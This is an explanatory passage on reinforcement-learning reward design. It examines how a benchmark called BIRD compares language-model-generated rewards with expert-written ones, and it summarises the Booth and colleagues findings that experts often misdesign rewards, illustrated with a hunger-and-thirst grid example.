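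BIRD doesn't test whether generated rewards match expert-written ones. None of the eight methods it compares, including ERA-U and ERA-S, trains a policy directly on the reference reward. The team did train such policies on MuJoCo, but only to collect sample steps for EPIC. BIRD's introduction describes generated rewards as typically far better than human-written ones, a claim about earlier work such as Eureka. The direct comparison by Lee and colleagues supports this claim on their 16 tasks.

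A direct comparison still needs a standard of success. If the standard is return under the reference reward, the policy that rocks in place scores as well as the HumanoidBench policies that came closest to the expert's idea of success. A separate benchmark score can be better. BIRD's comparison uses average forward speed, so rocking in place should score almost nothing, but an ugly or dangerous gait could still score well. If methods are judged by how similar their reward functions are to the reference, EPIC suggests that this similarity has little to do with how well the robot performs.

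The experts' rewards may also be flawed. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran the 24-person survey behind the 92% figure that Eureka cites for trial and error. They then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write rewards for the hunger and thirst grid from Singh and colleagues' experiments. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. More than half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

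One participant gave −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1.0 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is never to eat, even though the values look sensible as a ranking of the four situations. An agent that walks to the food, eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty and walks back earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.3 per step.

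At some point, most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. Experts who write rewards for robotics benchmarks have more than an hour, but their tasks are also much harder than managing two needs on a grid.

A reward can also suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Kendall's tau between the two resulting rankings of the rewards was 0.07. If there were no ties, this would mean that for about 54% of pairs, the same reward was better under both discount factors. Rankings across different algorithms agreed only slightly more. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the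 easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams who described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the learning algorithm produced a satisfactory policy. A reference reward tuned this way may depend on the algorithm its designers used, which affects any comparison between experts and language models. In the original Eureka tests, this dependence gave the experts' rewards an advantage. Lee and colleagues chose the algorithm that trained every policy, and RDA and Eureka used it to select their rewards, so the language models may have had the advantage in that comparison. BIRD also selects and tests its rewards with one algorithm per set of tasks, and the preprint doesn't report testing the winning rewards with another.
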